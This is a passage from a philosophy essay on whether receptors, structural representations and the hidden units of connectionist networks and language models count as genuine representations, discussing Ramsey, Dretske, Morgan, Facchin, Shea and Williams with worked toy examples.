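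Ramsey thinks Dretske asked exactly the right questions, but objects that a gun's firing pin meets Dretske's conditions too. The pin's movement depends in a lawlike way on somebody pulling the trigger, and it sets off the round. Gunsmiths put the pin there because its movement depends on the trigger. But nobody thinks the pin represents that somebody has pulled the trigger. It passes an effect from one part of the gun to another, and calling it a representation adds nothing. Sprevak gives the spark plug as a second case. If these things aren't representations, Dretske's conditions aren't sufficient, and a frog's cell or a hidden unit doesn't become a representation by meeting them.

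The example also shows why malfunction is a poor substitute for error. A pin that jams has failed to do its job, but it hasn't got anything wrong. A failure is a *mis*representation only if the thing that failed already had the job of representing, which is what Dretske was supposed to explain.

Ramsey has another counterexample, which I find weaker. He plants a tree in the garden for its shade. He plants it because the length of its shadow depends on the position of the sun, yet the shadow isn't there to represent the sun. The example shows that we can use a dependence without using the *information* that goes with it. This is possible in the garden because a shadow keeps people cool by blocking light. If we replaced the tree with a dial that followed the sun just as faithfully, the garden would be as hot as before. In the frog, we could replace the cells with anything else that responded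 to flies and could set off the tongue, and the frog would eat as well as before. The frog needs the cells for their correlation with flies, so they are less like the shadow than Ramsey's argument requires.

The firing pin doesn't have this weakness. We could replace it with an electrical igniter, and the gun would still work as long as the igniter responded to the trigger and set off the round. So a defender of Dretske has to find some other difference between the pin and the cell or accept that the pin is a representation too. Anyone who accepts this can still say that hidden units represent, but only in the sense that they are relays with a history.

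In a discussion of Gualtiero Piccinini's review *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Eric Thomson suggested that Dretske's account may work for some explanations and not for others. What a frog's cell indicates may help to explain why it became connected to the tongue, but the cell's firing is enough to explain why the tongue flicks now. That seems right, and it also applies to trained networks, because training strengthens a hidden unit's connections when its activity correlates with something useful. But it doesn't distinguish the frog's cell from a gun's firing pin, because the pin's dependence on the trigger also explains why the pin is there and contributes nothing further when the gun goes off.

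### Are networks limited to receptors?

Ramsey compares representation in cognitive science to the celestial spheres in astronomy. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a solid sphere carried the stars around the Earth and kept them in their relative positions. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns instead, which meant that the stars could stand still in empty space without a sphere, but he kept the sphere anyway. Ramsey thinks that connectionists and neuroscientists have likewise kept the notion of representation from classical theories, although nothing in their own theories functions as a representation. If so, cognitive science is unwittingly moving back towards behaviourism, the school of psychology it replaced.

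Tonneau replies that this depends on what one means by behaviourism. Some behaviourists explained an organism's behaviour by its past interactions with its environment, and the newer theories do not return to that approach. Others explained it by inner states that link stimulus and response, and Tonneau agrees that much of cognitive science resembles their work. But structural representations can belong to this second kind of behaviourism too. One of its proponents, Clark Hull, wrote in 1930 that an organism acquires an "intimate functional copy" of sequences of events in the world. Tonneau counts this as a structural representation, though Ramsey disagrees. Tonneau therefore sees the move from structural representations to networks as a switch between two versions of the same kind of behaviourism.

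In his review, Piccinini lays the book out as a ten-step argument and accepts only one premise, that tacit representations aren't genuine. Among the steps he disputes is the claim that connectionism is right. Ramsey replied in the comments that he doesn't make this claim in the book. His eliminativism about beliefs is conditional, as it was in 1990: if connectionist models of a certain sort are correct, then there are no beliefs. He pointed out that readers who find this conclusion crazy may treat it as a reason to reject the models.

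Another dispute, over whether connectionists can rely on the two notions that Ramsey approves of, matters more for networks. Piccinini says they can, and the two-switch network confirms this for the input-output notion. Garzón and Rodríguez defend a similar claim for structural representations. They call this a "beefing-up" strategy because it gives connectionist states the same credentials as classical ones.

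Their example is well chosen because it deals with family relationships, as Ramsey's diagram does. In 1986 Hinton trained a network to take a person and a relation as input, such as Bob and "the uncle of", and give the other person as output. After training, it could also give some correct answers about relationships that had not been in its training set. Garzón and Rodríguez say that the hidden layer had come to model the family tree, with patterns of activity in place of labels and arrows. They see no reason why the network should fail Ramsey's test if the diagram passes it.

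Ramsey had anticipated an appeal to cluster analysis and rejected it. To read clusters as a representational scheme, he wrote, one must "first assume the hidden units are, in fact, serving as representations". Garzón and Rodríguez answer that he is looking at the patterns one by one. One would judge the family diagram by whether the relations among the labels match the relations among the people, not by whether the label "Bob" on its own is connected to Bob. The same could be true of hidden patterns.

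This is a good answer to the charge that hidden patterns *must* be receptors, but it doesn't show that the network uses the match. The machine with the diagram gets from Bob to Mary by following the arrows, so rearranging the arrows would change its answers. Garzón and Rodríguez don't describe a comparable test on Hinton's network, and the arrangement of hidden patterns can make no difference to how well a network does its task. Townsend's face networks arranged the same people differently, yet all recognised them. Success on new relationships is some evidence that Hinton's network had learned more than its training examples, but not that it worked by using an inner family tree.

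Garzón and Rodríguez also complain that Ramsey had the simplest feedforward networks in mind. They prefer Dan Ryder's SINBAD, a model of the cerebral cortex in which cells receive most of their input from other cells in the same network. According to Ryder, such a network develops a structure that matches the structure of its environment. Ramsey knew of this model and agreed that it used structural representations, but regarded such theories as exceptions. So part of the disagreement is about how common model-building theories are, and counting them could settle that part. Ramsey made his claim about classical and connectionist theories only "by and large".

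Sprevak's point is more damaging because it uses Ramsey's own distinction between content and function. Being a receptor may settle what a state is about without settling what it does. In a car park with a sensor under every bay, an engineer could connect one sensor directly to the barrier, so that the barrier opens when that bay is free. That sensor would be a relay, like the firing pin. The engineer could instead connect all the sensors to a controller that stores the layout of the car park and works out the shortest route to a free bay. Each sensor would be unchanged and would still respond only to its own bay, but the controller would use the sensors' states in place of the bays when it compares routes. Ramsey accepts that job as representational.

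So showing that a hidden unit is a receptor isn't enough to show that it isn't a representation. One also has to know what the later layers do with its activity. Sprevak thinks that neuroscientists and connectionists generally treat detectors as parts of a model. An edge detector, for example, supplies the presence of an edge to a larger process that works out what is in view. But this describes how scientists usually think about such cells, and Ramsey's complaint was that they think about them wrongly. Whether a given brain or network really contains something like the controller depends on how it processes information.

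### Systems that we see as organisms

In *Representation Re-construed*, Mikio Akagi offers another defense of receptors, observing that scientists don't say that firing pins represent triggers. They would if they followed the rule that Ramsey attributes to them, so they must be following some other rule.

On Akagi's proposal, a state represents a condition if the condition regularly and reliably causes it and the state belongs to a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour. To see something as an organism, in Akagi's sense, is to attribute goals and behaviours to it, and to believe that the behaviours serve the goals and that mechanisms inside it produce the behaviours. Frogs easily qualify, but guns don't, because we don't normally think of a gun as having goals of its own, so the firing pin doesn't count as a representation. Goals also help determine what a state represents, since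 flies, unlike pellets, matter to a hungry frog.

Akagi's proposal handles doubtful cases well. Herbert, a robot built at MIT in the 1980s, collected empty drink cans around a laboratory. Some people are willing to say that Herbert was trying to find cans, while others insist that only its designers had goals. Akagi predicts that the first group will also be more willing to say that something in Herbert represented the cans, which seems plausible.

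Akagi also explains what scientists gain by talking of representations. A cell in the visual cortex detects an edge when it fires, and it also burns glucose. Calling it an edge representation identifies which description is relevant to what the animal does. This is useful, but the word "function" would provide the same benefit. Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, without needing to say that the heart represents anything.

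The proposal is also of limited help against Ramsey. He asked what a state does that makes it a representation, but on this account the answer depends partly on how we see the system around it. If we installed a copy of the gun's firing mechanism in a robot that we saw as having goals, the pin might become a representation even though it did exactly what it did before. Akagi accepts that the account describes when scientists *ascribe* representations and leaves open which states really are representations.

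Artificial networks are hard to fit into Akagi's account because a network such as NETtalk has no goals in any ordinary sense and is hard to see as an organism. Akagi mentions connectionist networks only in passing, as formal objects that researchers presume to be analogous to mechanisms in living things. That description fits the work of cognitive modellers in the 1980s, who offered their networks as models of minds. But an engineer who isn't modelling a mind can't use this analogy to justify saying that a hidden unit represents a vowel.

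### How far to trust the judgement call

Ramsey's verdicts depend on what we are naturally inclined to call a representation. In the book's last chapter, he tries to illustrate the difference between receptors and structural representations with two driverless cars that must each get through an S-shaped bend between walls.

Car A has a rod sticking out from each front corner. When a wall pushes a rod inwards, a mechanism turns the wheels away from the wall. Car B has a groove with the same shape as the track. As the car moves along the track, a rudder moves along the groove and turns the front wheels. Garzón and Rodríguez report that Ramsey finds it more natural to say that the groove in Car B stands in for the track than that the rods in Car A represent the walls.

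Tonneau doesn't share this reaction, though many people will, since the groove looks like a map. A key opens a door because its shape matches the lock, but it doesn't represent the lock. On his view, something can serve as a representation only for a user who has some other way of knowing what it represents, as a map-reader knows what distances and angles are. Car B knows nothing about tracks. Tonneau concludes that Ramsey should have rejected structural representations along with the rest.

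Garzón and Rodríguez reach a similar conclusion using the example of a secret agent who cuts a map into squares, puts them together in the wrong order and memorises the right one. The rearranged map no longer fits the territory in any straightforward way, but the agent can still use it to get around. They argue that no map fits the world by itself, and that maps work because people have learned to use them. If so, classical theories fail the job description challenge as well. They call this the "deflationary" strategy. I think it proves less than they believe. Car B has learned nothing and belongs to no community of map-readers, but it still gets around the bend because of the shape of its groove. Their argument gives us a reason not to call the groove a map, but it doesn't affect the explanation of how the car steers.

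Experts also disagree about whether real machines use representations. The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the flywheel turns faster, a pair of spinning arms rises and closes the steam valve. In the 1990s van Gelder used the governor as an example of a machine that works without representations, and Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the flywheel. Both understood how the governor works and still disagreed about whether it represents anything, so a judgement call can't settle this kind of dispute.

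Surveys of scientists don't provide a firmer standard. According to a summary by Downes, one recent paper on psychology and neuroscience identified three concepts behind the word "representation": being about something, responding to it, and carrying information. The paper judged scientists' use of the word to be unclear and confused. One of its studies compared brain activity that a wider network uses with activity that merely correlates with a stimulus, which is close to the distinction Ramsey cares about. *Commentary on Favela and Machery, "Investigating the concept of representation"* points out that "function" can mean either what a part does in a system or what it is *for*, and that short survey instructions can blur the two.

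Ramsey can fairly reply that if we may define "representation" as we like, the question of whether a system has representations becomes worthless. In the same way, we could prove that machines are conscious by defining consciousness as electrical activity. Calling something a representation also leads people to expect certain things of the system, for instance that some of its mistakes come from representing the world falsely. A theorist who uses the word for mere relays encourages these expectations without justifying them.

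That is a good reason to keep the word close to its ordinary meaning, and it makes the challenge worth answering, but it doesn't make the intuitions reliable where people disagree. We don't need intuition to decide whether the organ is a pump, because we can test whether it moves material. The nearest equivalent for a network would be to test whether its later stages use an inner state as a stand-in for something else, for example by rearranging the relations among its states and checking whether the outputs change to match. The family diagram would pass this test, but the firing pin couldn't, because it has no inner relations to rearrange.

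In his later work Ramsey has defended the notion of representation as much as he has attacked it. He had already said in the comments on Piccinini's review that he was protecting it from a "creeping deflationism" on which virtually everything represents. In *Defending Representation Realism* (2021), he considers three theories that try to keep talk of representation while claiming less for it, and argues that each either misdescribes scientific practice or turns into plain realism or eliminativism. In *Must Cognition Be Representational?* (2015), he argues against *defining* cognition as representational, partly because this would turn an empirical theory of the mind into a truth by definition.

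The most important change for networks comes in Ramsey's *Untangling two questions about mental representation* (2016). He uses the distinction he had drawn with the compass to argue that some supposedly competing theories of representation are complementary, because some explain what makes a state function as a representation and others explain its content. He applies this to the maps that some researchers find in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that animals use to navigate. On such a view, a cell could belong to a map because of how the animal uses it, and still get its content from the place that makes it fire. This is close to what Sprevak had proposed for receptors in 2011, and it leaves open the possibility that some hidden units in a trained network work the same way.

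## Internal models and detectors, 2013 to 2025

Ramsey's verdict on connectionist networks depends on a sharp distinction between structural representations, such as the S-shaped groove in Car B, and receptors, such as a gun's firing pin. Only structural representations pass his test. But if receptors are a simple kind of structural representation, hidden units may pass too. And if structural representations do nothing that receptors can't do, inner maps fail along with hidden units. Some philosophers later argued for each of these conclusions, and others tried to redefine the distinction so that experiments could check it.

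### What structural similarity is

Structural similarity is a mapping that preserves relations. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, take their definition from O'Brien and Opie. Pair each inner state $v$ with one thing outside, $f(v)$, and pair each relation $R$ among the states with one relation $R'$ among the things. The states are structurally similar to the things if, whenever the relation holds between two states, its partner holds between the corresponding things:

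$$R(v_1, v_2) \Rightarrow R'(f(v_1), f(v_2))$$

This has to work for only some of the states and relations. The paired relations can also differ in kind. In a thermometer, for example, "longer than" among columns of mercury is paired with "hotter than" among temperatures.

An isomorphism is a structure-preserving mapping that is one-to-one and leaves nothing out on either side. A homomorphism also preserves structure but can be many-to-one. For example, a bathroom scale that shows only whole kilograms gives the same reading for 70.1 kg and 70.3 kg, but its readings still rise with weight. In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) thinks theories of structural representation need the looser notion because representations are rarely perfect copies.

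Such mappings are easy to find. Say a hidden unit has an activation of 0.1 when the input is "Paris", 0.4 for "Berlin" and 0.7 for "Warsaw". If we pair "more active than" with "further east than", the activations are structurally similar to the cities. But they are just as similar to Mercury, Venus and Earth, ordered by distance from the sun, and to any other three things that have an order. If we can also make up relations, we don't need an order. We can define a relation that holds only from a cup to a spoon and pair it with "is the brother of". The cup and the spoon then match Bob and Jim.

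If similarity were enough for representation, every state would represent countless things. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* traces this problem to the freedom to choose any structure among the vehicles, and proposes counting only the similarities that a system uses.

Two networks that contain the same hidden unit illustrate the difference. The *east network* receives two cities, passes each through a copy of the unit, and subtracts the second activation from the first. If the result is positive, the output is that the first city is further east. The *country network* receives one city and looks up the unit's activation in a list that pairs 0.1 with France, 0.4 with Germany and 0.7 with Poland.

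If we swap the activations for Paris and Berlin, the country network works as well as before once we also swap the first two entries in its list. The east network now wrongly puts Paris east of Berlin, and it has no list to correct because it uses the difference between two activations. In both networks, the original order of the activations matches the order of the cities, but only the east network uses this match.

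### Oil lights and body clocks

Morgan argues that there is no distinction between receptors and structural representations. The argument begins with a gap in Ramsey's account. A rat's inner map could match many things, so matching alone doesn't make it a map of the rat's surroundings. One of Ramsey's answers is that what the map represents depends on what we are trying to explain, which in this case is how the rat finds its way home. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until scientists studied rats.

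The psychologist Randy Gallistel offers conditions for representation that don't depend on a theorist. On his account, an inner system represents an outer one if it is homomorphic to the outer system, the outer system's influence sets up and maintains that match, and the inner system guides the animal's behaviour towards the outer one.

Dretske's conditions for a receptor are almost the same but don't mention a homomorphism. Morgan thinks receptors that meet them have one anyway. In fruit flies, certain nerve cells that help the fly avoid heat become more active as the temperature rises, so their activity levels have the same order as the temperatures. A detector with only two states has a simpler homomorphism, in which "on" corresponds to present and "off" to absent. A car's oil light makes fewer distinctions than its fuel gauge, but Morgan sees no reason to deny that the light measures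 something.

The roughly 24-hour body clock found in almost all organisms meets both sets of conditions. Daylight keeps this biochemical cycle in step with the sun, and Gallistel and Dretske each count it as a representation. The clock of a Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived in darkness for millions of years fails both sets. It has a 47-hour cycle and doesn't respond to anything in the environment that it could help the fish deal with.

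Plants have body clocks too. *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight to face the coming sunrise, and it can do so for several days without sunlight. The plant seems to be using an internal stand-in for something absent, which many philosophers take to be the mark of a mind. Ramsey told Morgan that plant clocks might well count as structural representations. Morgan concludes that neither the notion of a structural representation nor that of a detector captures what is special about *mental* representations, such as those in memory and imagination.

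Morgan also accuses Ramsey of a double standard. Ramsey rejects receptors partly because nothing like learning or inference takes place when they operate. But Car B doesn't learn or infer anything either, and Ramsey accepts its groove as a representation. This is a fair complaint. To answer it, Ramsey needs a difference between the groove and the firing pin that doesn't depend on how much either process seems like thinking.

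The argument about two-state detectors is weaker. "On" and "off" are related only by being different, which is true of any two conditions, so the homomorphism adds nothing to the correlation that already made the light a detector. Gauges are harder to classify. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that structural representations are just analog ones, such as thermometers and clocks. Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, separates the two ideas. When similar firing rates stand for similar numbers, Shea calls the representations organized but not yet structural.

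The most useful example for networks in Morgan's paper is a network that Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained in 1988 to work out the shape of objects from their shading. Some of its units responded to lines and edges, like the edge detectors in the visual cortex. But an analysis of their role in the network suggested that they were extracting curvature. Knowing what activates a unit is therefore not enough to know what it is for.

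### Changing the similarity

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski defend the distinction between internal models and detectors by arguing that how similar an inner structure is to its target causally affects how well the system performs its task. They adopt the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which one variable causes another if, in some circumstances, changing only the first would change the second.

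Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains place cells. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for nearby places tend to be active together. They imagine an experiment in which a researcher distorts this pattern of joint activity after a rat has learned a maze. If the rat uses the match between the pattern and the maze, then the greater the distortion, the worse the rat should be at finding food.

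The east network behaves this way. Its three cities form three pairs, and it gets all three right with the original activations, two after Paris and Berlin exchange activations, and none after a complete reversal. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski note that in real systems the relation holds only up to a point, because a map that copied every detail would be too cumbersome to use.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the map determines what the rat does, but whether the rat succeeds depends on how well the map fits the maze. If we replace the rat's map of maze A with a map of maze B, the rat will take wrong turns in maze A, but the same turns would lead it to the food in maze B. We therefore can't predict success from the map or the maze alone. This is their reply to an objection one might raise, that the map explains the rat's success without the similarity, since the researcher changes only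 the map.

This is a good answer, but it doesn't yet separate maps from detectors. Nirshberg and Shapiro, who side with Morgan, pointed out in 2020 that a frog's success in catching flies depends in the same way on the fit between its cells and the flies. If the cells fire when there are no flies, the frog still flicks its tongue but catches nothing.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski therefore need a further argument, and they use the example of a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. Normally the strip's shape at 33° is closer to its shape at 34° than to its shape at 17°. They say the thermostat could still work if the strip were changed so that this was no longer true, provided that each shape occurred at its own temperature and put the furnace into the right state. The relations among the shapes don't matter, whereas a map is useless if the relations among its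 parts are scrambled.

But an ordinary thermostat would stop working properly after this change. Its strip opens a contact when the room reaches the chosen temperature, so its shapes at all higher temperatures must also keep the contact open. If the strip at 33° took a shape close to the one for 17°, the heating would come on in a hot room. The imagined thermostat works only because it has a separate rule for each shape, like the list in the country network. The ordinary thermostat therefore makes slight use of a structural similarity, and the test classifies it differently from the way Gładziejewski and Miłkowski want. This is awkward for their example, but the test still gives a clear answer.

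They also distinguish detectors from structural representations by what controls behaviour. Someone who knows a route by heart turns left at the church and right at the second crossing, reacting to each landmark. A visitor with satellite navigation follows directions that depend on a stored map. Detectors work like the first method, because the surroundings control what happens next. A structural representation controls behaviour from inside the system, so it can also be used offline. For example, a rat's place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes while the rat is asleep or planning.

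For networks, this condition gives different results from the scrambling test. NETtalk's hidden units seem purely reactive, while an Elman network's hidden state depends partly on its own earlier states. The east network also reacts to its input, but that input is the *name* of a city, and the network has no contact with the city itself. Its response to two names depends on an order stored in its weights.

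### A difference of degree

Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that a detector is the limiting case of a structural representation. They describe a spring scale whose spring stretches by one centimetre for every full gram. A second spring stretches by the same amount for every two grams, another for every four, and so on. The last spring in the series moves only when the load reaches 100 kilograms, which makes it a simple switch. The similarity between length and weight gets coarser at each step but never disappears.

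The series shows that no step turns a model into a detector. The two ends can still differ in ways that matter, just as some people are bald even though baldness has no precise boundary. The structure available for a system to use runs out along the series. With many lengths, a later stage can compare two loads or work out how much heavier one is, but with a switch it can only respond to one state or the other.

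They also answer the scrambled thermostat case by saying that whether states resemble a target depends on how the system reads them. The cells of a grid that shows a square can be laid out in a single row. The row doesn't look like a square, but it still works as a picture of one if later processing treats the right cells as neighbours. In the same way, the scrambled shapes might still resemble the temperatures, given the right key.

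This is right about the row of cells, but if any key is allowed, every code resembles its target and the triviality problem returns. Considering the size of the key helps. A network that listed which city in each pair is further east would need 4,950 entries for 100 cities. The east network needs one subtraction, and it can compare a new city with all the others as soon as that city has a suitable activation. A system uses a structure when one operation on the relations replaces many separate entries.

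Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Shea argues that the monkeys respond to each call separately, so they make no use of any match between the relations among the calls and the relations among the predators. Nirshberg and Shapiro accept this account of how the calls work but, unlike Shea, classify each single call as a structural representation of its predator.

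### Facchin's capacitor

In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin accepts that the distinction between receptors and structural representations fails, but draws the opposite conclusion from Morgan's. Facchin takes it as given that receptors aren't representations and argues that structural representations aren't either. The target is Gładziejewski's demanding account, whose four conditions are modelled on what ordinary maps do.

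| Condition | How a street map meets it | How a receptor can meet it, according to Facchin |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity to the target | Distances on paper match distances in town | A thermostat's strip gets longer as the room gets hotter |
| The system uses the similarity to guide action | We choose the shortest route | The strip's states must follow one another as the temperatures do |
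| Use without contact with the target | We plan a trip from home | A robot searches for an object that it can't currently sense |
| The system can detect errors | We get lost and blame the map | A robot's units respond to a mismatch between expected and actual sensor states |

The second row is Facchin's reply to the scrambled thermostat. Even if the shapes of the strip don't need any particular order, the sequence in which they occur matters. If the room goes from cold to warm to hot, the strip has to go through the corresponding states in that order, or the furnace will do the wrong thing. Facchin concludes that every receptor uses at least this similarity.

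But the sequence is right whenever the state at each moment is right, and nobody can disturb the sequence without making the state wrong at some moment. Woodward's account requires that we be able to change the order in time by itself, and we can't. Nothing in the thermostat compares its state now with its state an hour ago either, so Facchin has redescribed the correlation.

The third row has a similar problem. In the experiment, Inman Harvey and colleagues used simulated evolution to develop a network that made a robot follow a moving target. When the target was out of view, a unit that fed its own noisy output back into itself set the robot spinning until it found the target. The robot acts while the target is absent, but no state of that unit varies with where the target might be, so it is hard to see what would stand in for the target.

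Facchin's best case is an invented fire alarm. A smoke detector on the ceiling rings a bell when smoke reaches it. Fires in this building also produce heavy, toxic fumes that stay near the floor after the fire is out, and the detector can't sense them there. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the alarm is on and keeps the bell ringing afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge matches the amount of fumes even though the fumes never touch the device. A timer and a heat-sensitive strip check for errors by silencing the bell if the temperature doesn't rise.

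Facchin argues that the capacitor meets all four conditions even though it obviously only powers the bell. If so, the conditions don't describe a representational job, and structural representations fail Ramsey's test.

The error check does not quite meet the fourth condition, because it can detect that there was no fire but not that the charge is wrong for the amount of fumes. Otherwise, the capacitor does better than Facchin's thermostat. If it drained twice as fast, the bell would stop while the fumes were still dangerous, so the device depends on the charge matching the fumes. Someone who accepts the groove in Car B could call the falling charge a very simple model of the clearing fumes. Facchin relies on our reluctance to say this. Ramsey relied on the same kind of reaction, so the argument is fair against Ramsey, but it won't persuade anyone who reacts differently.

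### Three options for networks

One option is to count both receptors and structural representations as representations. Artiga (2026) calls views that accept detectors liberal. Hidden units then represent, as modellers always said, but so do oil lights and the clocks in plants. Hidden units would represent only in the sense that they are relays with a history, and Ramsey never denied that they are.

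Facchin counts neither as representations, at least as philosophers have defined them so far. This completes Ramsey's case against networks but undermines his case for classical theories, because the machine that follows arrows around a family tree would no longer have representations either. It also treats the east network and the country network alike, although they work differently.

The remaining option is to count only the similarities that a network exploits. Whether a network has representations then depends on the network, and even on the relation in question. The tug-of-war network qualifies because its predictions depend on the match between its sums of weights and people's strengths. The arrangement of people in Townsend's face networks doesn't seem to qualify, since the networks did well without sharing an arrangement. This option fits the evidence best because it reflects a difference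 in how the networks process information. It also means that a plot of clusters alone can't show whether a network has an inner model.

### Language models

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this option to language models trained only on text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that such a model has no access to what words are about. They compared it to a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages without having seen the things they describe. Structural similarity might answer this objection, because a model's states could match how things in the world are arranged without the model having any contact with them.

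Researchers have found such matches. Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that the activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in activation space that correspond to the locations of places and the dates of events. Williams warns that this isn't enough. The statistics of how words like "navy" and "turquoise" are used may have much the same structure as the colours, so a model could be using a match with the words, while the match with the colours is a side effect.

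Williams divides exploitation into two questions. *Causal sensitivity* concerns whether later processing responds to the relations among the inner states. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and the differences may match something, but nothing in the brain responds to them. *Success relevance* concerns whether the match with a particular target helps the system do its task. If the activity in a frog's brain happened to match the positions of distant asteroids, the match wouldn't help the frog.

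Some evidence of sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who studied how language models name capital cities. They found a step that adds a particular vector to the activations, turning "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", the model favoured "Beijing". This resembles the subtraction in the east network, since one operation works for many countries. But it explains only part of the behaviour, as the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

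Success is harder to define, because it isn't clear what a language model's task is. Williams bases the answer on how the model is trained. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, so success means giving a probable continuation. In later training with human feedback, people also reward answers for being helpful and true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard about it, "Warsaw" would still be the right answer for a model that only predicts text, but wrong for one whose task is to name the capital.

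The contrast is probably less sharp than this suggests. People who haven't heard the news will also reward "Warsaw", so human feedback favours what the raters believe. Pretraining also depends on the facts, since people wrote "Warsaw" so often largely because it *was* the capital. In any case, Williams doesn't think the task settles the matter, since a model that only predicts text might use an inner model of the world to do it.

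To find out, Williams proposes changing the arrangement of a model's activations in two ways, so that it fits either the world or the statistics of words more closely, and comparing the effects on performance. This requires cases where the world and the word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital.

Chen and colleagues came close to such an experiment in 2023. They used probes to find directions in two language models that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations for a city away from its correct position. The models became clearly worse at identifying the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the correct position helped only slightly. But cities in the same country also tend to appear in similar texts, so the push may have disturbed the activations' correspondence to patterns in text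 as well as to positions on the map. Chen and colleagues didn't test the two separately. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

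## Does content explain success?

Williams had to decide what counts as success for a language model before asking whether an inner map of the world helps it succeed. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) builds a general theory of content on the same idea. A state gets its content from its part in explaining how a system succeeds at a task, so correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Shea's earlier account of hidden-layer clusters took the meaning of the output units for granted, but in 2018 he also tried to explain where a standard of correctness could come from.

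### Tasks, feedback and useful correlations

Shea calls an outcome a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce the outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Second, either somebody must have designed the system to produce that outcome, or a *stabilising process* must have kept the behaviour in place because of its past effects. Shea recognises three such processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an organism's survival. He deliberately keeps the list short so that leaking doesn't count as a task function of a gas hose that goes on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it.

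An *exploitable relation* is a relation between an inner state and the world that the system can use. It may be a structural match, like the one the east network uses, or a correlation. A state $F$ correlates with a condition $G$ if the presence of $F$ changes the probability of $G$:

$$P(G \mid F) \neq P(G)$$

Shea adds that the correlation must hold for the same reason wherever the system relies on it. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and the same shade on leaves happens to be a sign of poison. Someone who avoids the leaves because they learned to avoid green meat is right only by luck.

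Every state correlates with many things. Shea takes a state's content to be the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains the system's performance. The cells that make a frog flick its tongue correlate with small dark things, but this explains how frogs get fed only if we add that small dark things are often edible. The cells also correlate with flying food, which explains how frogs get fed without that addition, so on Shea's account they represent flying food.

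His simplest example is a cart that runs along a track to a charging point. One internal register, $r$, correlates with the cart's position, and another, $t$, with the charger's. The cart computes the difference $\delta = t - r$ and drives at a speed that depends on it, until the difference is zero. At first $t$ changes at random, but when the cart happens to reach the charger, the recharge fixes the value of $t$. If the charger is at 10 and the cart starts at 3, the difference is 7, and the cart drives until it reaches 10. If a fault makes $r$ read 2 too high, the difference reaches zero when the cart is at 8, and it stops short. We can explain the failure by saying that $r$ misrepresented the cart's position.

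Suppose an earthquake in a workshop throws together an identical cart by chance. It moves exactly as the first one does, but on Shea's account nothing it does counts as success or failure, and its registers have no contents, until it has spent some time recharging. So two carts can be physically identical and move identically even though only one represents anything. This result is odd if content is meant to explain movements, but reasonable if it is meant to explain success.

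### A network that sorts objects

Shea applies the theory to ALCOVE, John Kruschke's 1992 network model of categorisation. Its input nodes respond to features such as size and brightness, each hidden node responds to one object, and there is one output node for each category. Training adjusts how much each feature counts and the weights between the hidden and output nodes. Shea supposes that the network puts objects into boxes, and that feedback replaces weights that lead to the wrong box and keeps those that lead to the right one.

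With four objects, such a network is small enough to follow by hand:

| Object | Size | Brightness | Inside | Right box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | dark | hollow | A |
| 2 | large | bright | hollow | A |
| 3 | small | bright | solid | B |
| 4 | large | dark | solid | B |

The network can't detect what is inside an object, and neither size nor brightness alone is enough to choose the box. Suppose also that the objects arrive at different places and a robot arm adjusts its reach. Putting solid objects into box B is then a task function of the trained network. The network does this for objects that look quite different and in different circumstances, because feedback kept the weights that led to this outcome.

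When hidden node 3 is active, the object is more likely to be small and bright, to be object 3, to be solid, and to land in box B. According to Shea, the best explanation of the sorting is that the input nodes represent features, the hidden nodes represent individual objects, and the output nodes represent both the category and the box, because their activity reflects the object's category and causes the object to land in the box.

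When object 3 arrives in good light, the input nodes represent it as small and bright, hidden node 3 represents it as object 3, and it ends up in box B. When a shadow falls on it, the brightness node represents it as dark, hidden node 1 becomes active, and the object ends up in box A with the hollow ones. The misrepresentation began at the brightness node. If the network had represented the object correctly but the arm had dropped it into the wrong box, the failure would have involved no misrepresentation. So when we attribute a failure to misrepresentation, we do say something about where the process went wrong.

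Misrepresentation doesn't always lead to failure, though. If hidden node 4 responds to object 3, the object still ends up in box B, since objects 3 and 4 are both solid. This causes trouble for a test Shea suggests, in which a state represents whatever correlation would improve performance most if strengthened. Suppose the wrong hidden node responds 10% of the time, with each of the three wrong nodes equally likely. One of the three leads to the right box anyway, so the network succeeds about 93% of the time. Removing all the errors raises this to 100%, but so does removing only the confusions between hollow and solid objects. The test therefore can't determine whether node 3 represents object 3 or just a solid object. Shea admits this and decides in favour of object 3, because the other reading leaves out a step the network takes to reach its answer.

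### Is the causal story enough?

A sceptic can describe all of this without mentioning contents. Object 3 reflected little light in the shadow, so the brightness node had a low activation, which spread through the weighted connections until the arm moved to box A. The training history explains why box B would have been right, since the trainer's feedback favoured box B for solid objects and the weights changed accordingly. This already seems to explain both success and failure.

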